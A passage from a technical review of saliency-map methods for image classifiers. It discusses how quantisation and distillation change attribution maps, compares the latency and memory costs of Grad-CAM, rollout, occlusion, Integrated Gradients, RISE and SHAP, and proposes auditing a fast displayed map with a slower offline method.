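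A map can change without becoming less faithful. For EfficientNet-B0, the LIME maps had an insertion AUC minus deletion AUC of 0.156 at full precision and 0.179 at 8 bits (higher is better), even though the two sets of maps barely correlated. But very different maps can get the same score, as rollout and occlusion did on qZACH-ViT, so such results don't establish Rabbi and colleagues' conclusion that conversion didn't noticeably change the features behind the predictions.

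They also examined images that a network classified correctly only before conversion. For every network, the average correlation between the Grad-CAM maps from before and after conversion was negative on these images, and they infer that the converted networks relied on different regions. This is plausible, but if each map explained its own model's answer, one would show evidence for "pizza" and the other for "steak", so the maps could differ even if the networks used the same evidence.

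In *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2020) found a similar effect with other kinds of compression. They trained a network with 0.29 million parameters to imitate one with 15.22 million. Among correctly classified images, the share of Grad-CAM maps with their highest point on the object fell from 80.2% to 67.3%. Adding a training term that rewarded the small network for matching the large one's maps raised the share to 79.1%.

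Park and colleagues describe the changed maps as distorted, but a small network may use the background more, and a map that moves off the object would then be correct. The extra training term may have made the network rely on the object again, or it may only have made the maps look that way. Removal tests on the compressed network would be better evidence than the position of the map's highest point.

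### Working to a time limit

Cost should decide between methods when a map has to arrive before a deadline. Basaran and Dressler (2025), in *XAI-on-RAN*, split the total delay into three parts:

T_total = T_inf + T_xai + T_comm

T_inf is the time for the prediction, T_xai the time for the explanation and T_comm the time for communication. The model predicts download speeds in a mobile network, where control decisions come every 10 to 100 milliseconds. Prediction took 5.2 milliseconds. Reading the attention weights added 0.6 milliseconds, while combining attention with five steps of Integrated Gradients added 2.8, for a total of 8.1. SHAP, the approach behind Kernel SHAP, added about 15 milliseconds with 16 samples in an offline test, so it would miss a 10-millisecond deadline but meet a 100-millisecond one.

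Basaran and Dressler also describe attention as the least faithful of the three, but their numbers don't clearly support this. In their paired comparison, the combined method beat attention by a median of 0.17 and SHAP by 0.41, which suggests SHAP was the least faithful. The paper is more useful for its latency breakdown than for its ranking, especially since the model doesn't classify images.

A time limit should be used only to rule out methods that are too slow, not to rank the rest. Suppose a factory camera allows 50 milliseconds per product on the hardware that Angelakis used. Occlusion (81.4 milliseconds) and his version of Integrated Gradients (623.4) are too slow. The built-in map (9.9) and gradient-weighted rollout (22.4) both fit. Finishing 12.5 milliseconds sooner doesn't help the factory, so it should choose the map that does better on faithfulness tests.

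The time limit is often loose when a person reads the result. In *MIRROR*, Nagarajan and Venkatapathy (2026) ran a chest X-ray classifier that took about 100 milliseconds per case on an ordinary processor, and Grad-CAM added 36 to 41 milliseconds. A radiologist would hardly notice the difference. They did not measure the quality of the maps, so their experiment shows how much time Grad-CAM adds but not how useful its maps are.

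When a classifier is accessed through an interface, communication can account for most of the time needed to produce an explanation. If each request takes 50 milliseconds and the server accepts one image at a time, 4,000 RISE masks take 200 seconds. The user can still get the prediction immediately and wait for the map only when it is needed. *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems* (2026) proposes a separate service that explains existing models and can store and reuse its explanations. A stored map can safely be reused for the same image and model version, but using it for a similar image would be a guess.

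### Memory

A forward pass can discard most intermediate values as it goes, but a backward pass normally needs them. *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (2019) points out that some devices lack the memory to store these values, so gradient methods can't run on those devices.

Attention weights also take up memory. One block of qZACH-ViT has eight heads, each with 196 × 196 weights. At four bytes per weight, that is about 1.17 mebibytes for one image, or four times the size of the converted model file. Rollout can average the heads immediately and keep only an eighth of this. The built-in map needs 196 scores per class at each of its two stages. RISE needs little more memory than prediction if it processes the masks one by one, but this is slower than batching them.

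Memory limits can also force a change of model. The online version of MIRROR replaces both the X-ray classifier and Grad-CAM with a large vision-language model, because the original software doesn't fit within the hosting service's limits. The new model returns probabilities and a box around each finding. The box may be useful, but it doesn't show what the original classifier used.

### Showing one map and auditing another

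Small differences in time add up when a system explains every image. At 9.9 milliseconds each, a million built-in maps take 9,900 seconds, or 2.75 hours. At 623.4 milliseconds, the same number of Integrated Gradients maps takes about 173 hours, or just over a week. Explaining a random sample of 10,000 images makes even slow methods affordable:

| Method | Time per image | One million images | Sample of 10,000 |
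|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in map | 9.9 ms | 2.75 hours | 1.7 minutes |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 22.4 ms | 6.2 hours | 3.7 minutes |
| Occlusion | 81.4 ms | 22.6 hours | 13.6 minutes |
| Integrated Gradients, 32 steps | 623.4 ms | 173 hours | 1.7 hours |
| RISE, 4,000 masks | about 1.4 s | about 396 hours | about 4 hours |

The time in the RISE row is Angelakis's time for 128 masks, scaled up. All these times come from his source models. Better batching would probably make Integrated Gradients much faster.

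It therefore makes sense to show users heat maps from a fast method and check a sample of them offline with a slower one. Basaran and Dressler suggest keeping SHAP for these checks. Jia and colleagues use RISE as an offline reference and advise developers to publish faithfulness scores and the details of the removal test with any heat map they deploy.

The audit should run on the deployed model where possible. If the fast map comes from the converted model and the slow one from the source model, a difference between the maps could come from the conversion or from the methods. Running the same method on both models isolates the effect of conversion, while the two methods should be compared on a single model.

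The displayed map may be correct even when the methods disagree, because they may measure different quantities. Innani and colleagues treat disagreement as a reason for a pathologist to review the case, since it may come from a fault in one method or from a prediction that is hard to explain. They reasonably regard agreement as stronger evidence, but two methods can share a fault. If black squares disrupt the classifier, for example, RISE and occlusion may both highlight the same misleading region.

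A more useful audit also runs removal tests on both maps, with a random removal order for comparison and more than one fill value. If the displayed map does no better than random while the slow map does much better, the displayed map is missing regions that affect the output. Comparison with RISE revealed this problem in Grad-CAM on the wafer images, though the test used only a zero fill. A sudden rise in disagreement after a software update is also informative, because the normal level of disagreement between the methods can't explain it.

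Random sampling finds common faults more reliably than rare ones. If the displayed map fails on one image in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly include some failures. If it fails on one in 10,000, the sample has a 37% chance of including none. Even an audit that finds no failures doesn't show that the map is right for a particular patient. A doctor who wants to rely on the map can run the slow method on that patient's image, which would take a second or two at the speeds in the table.
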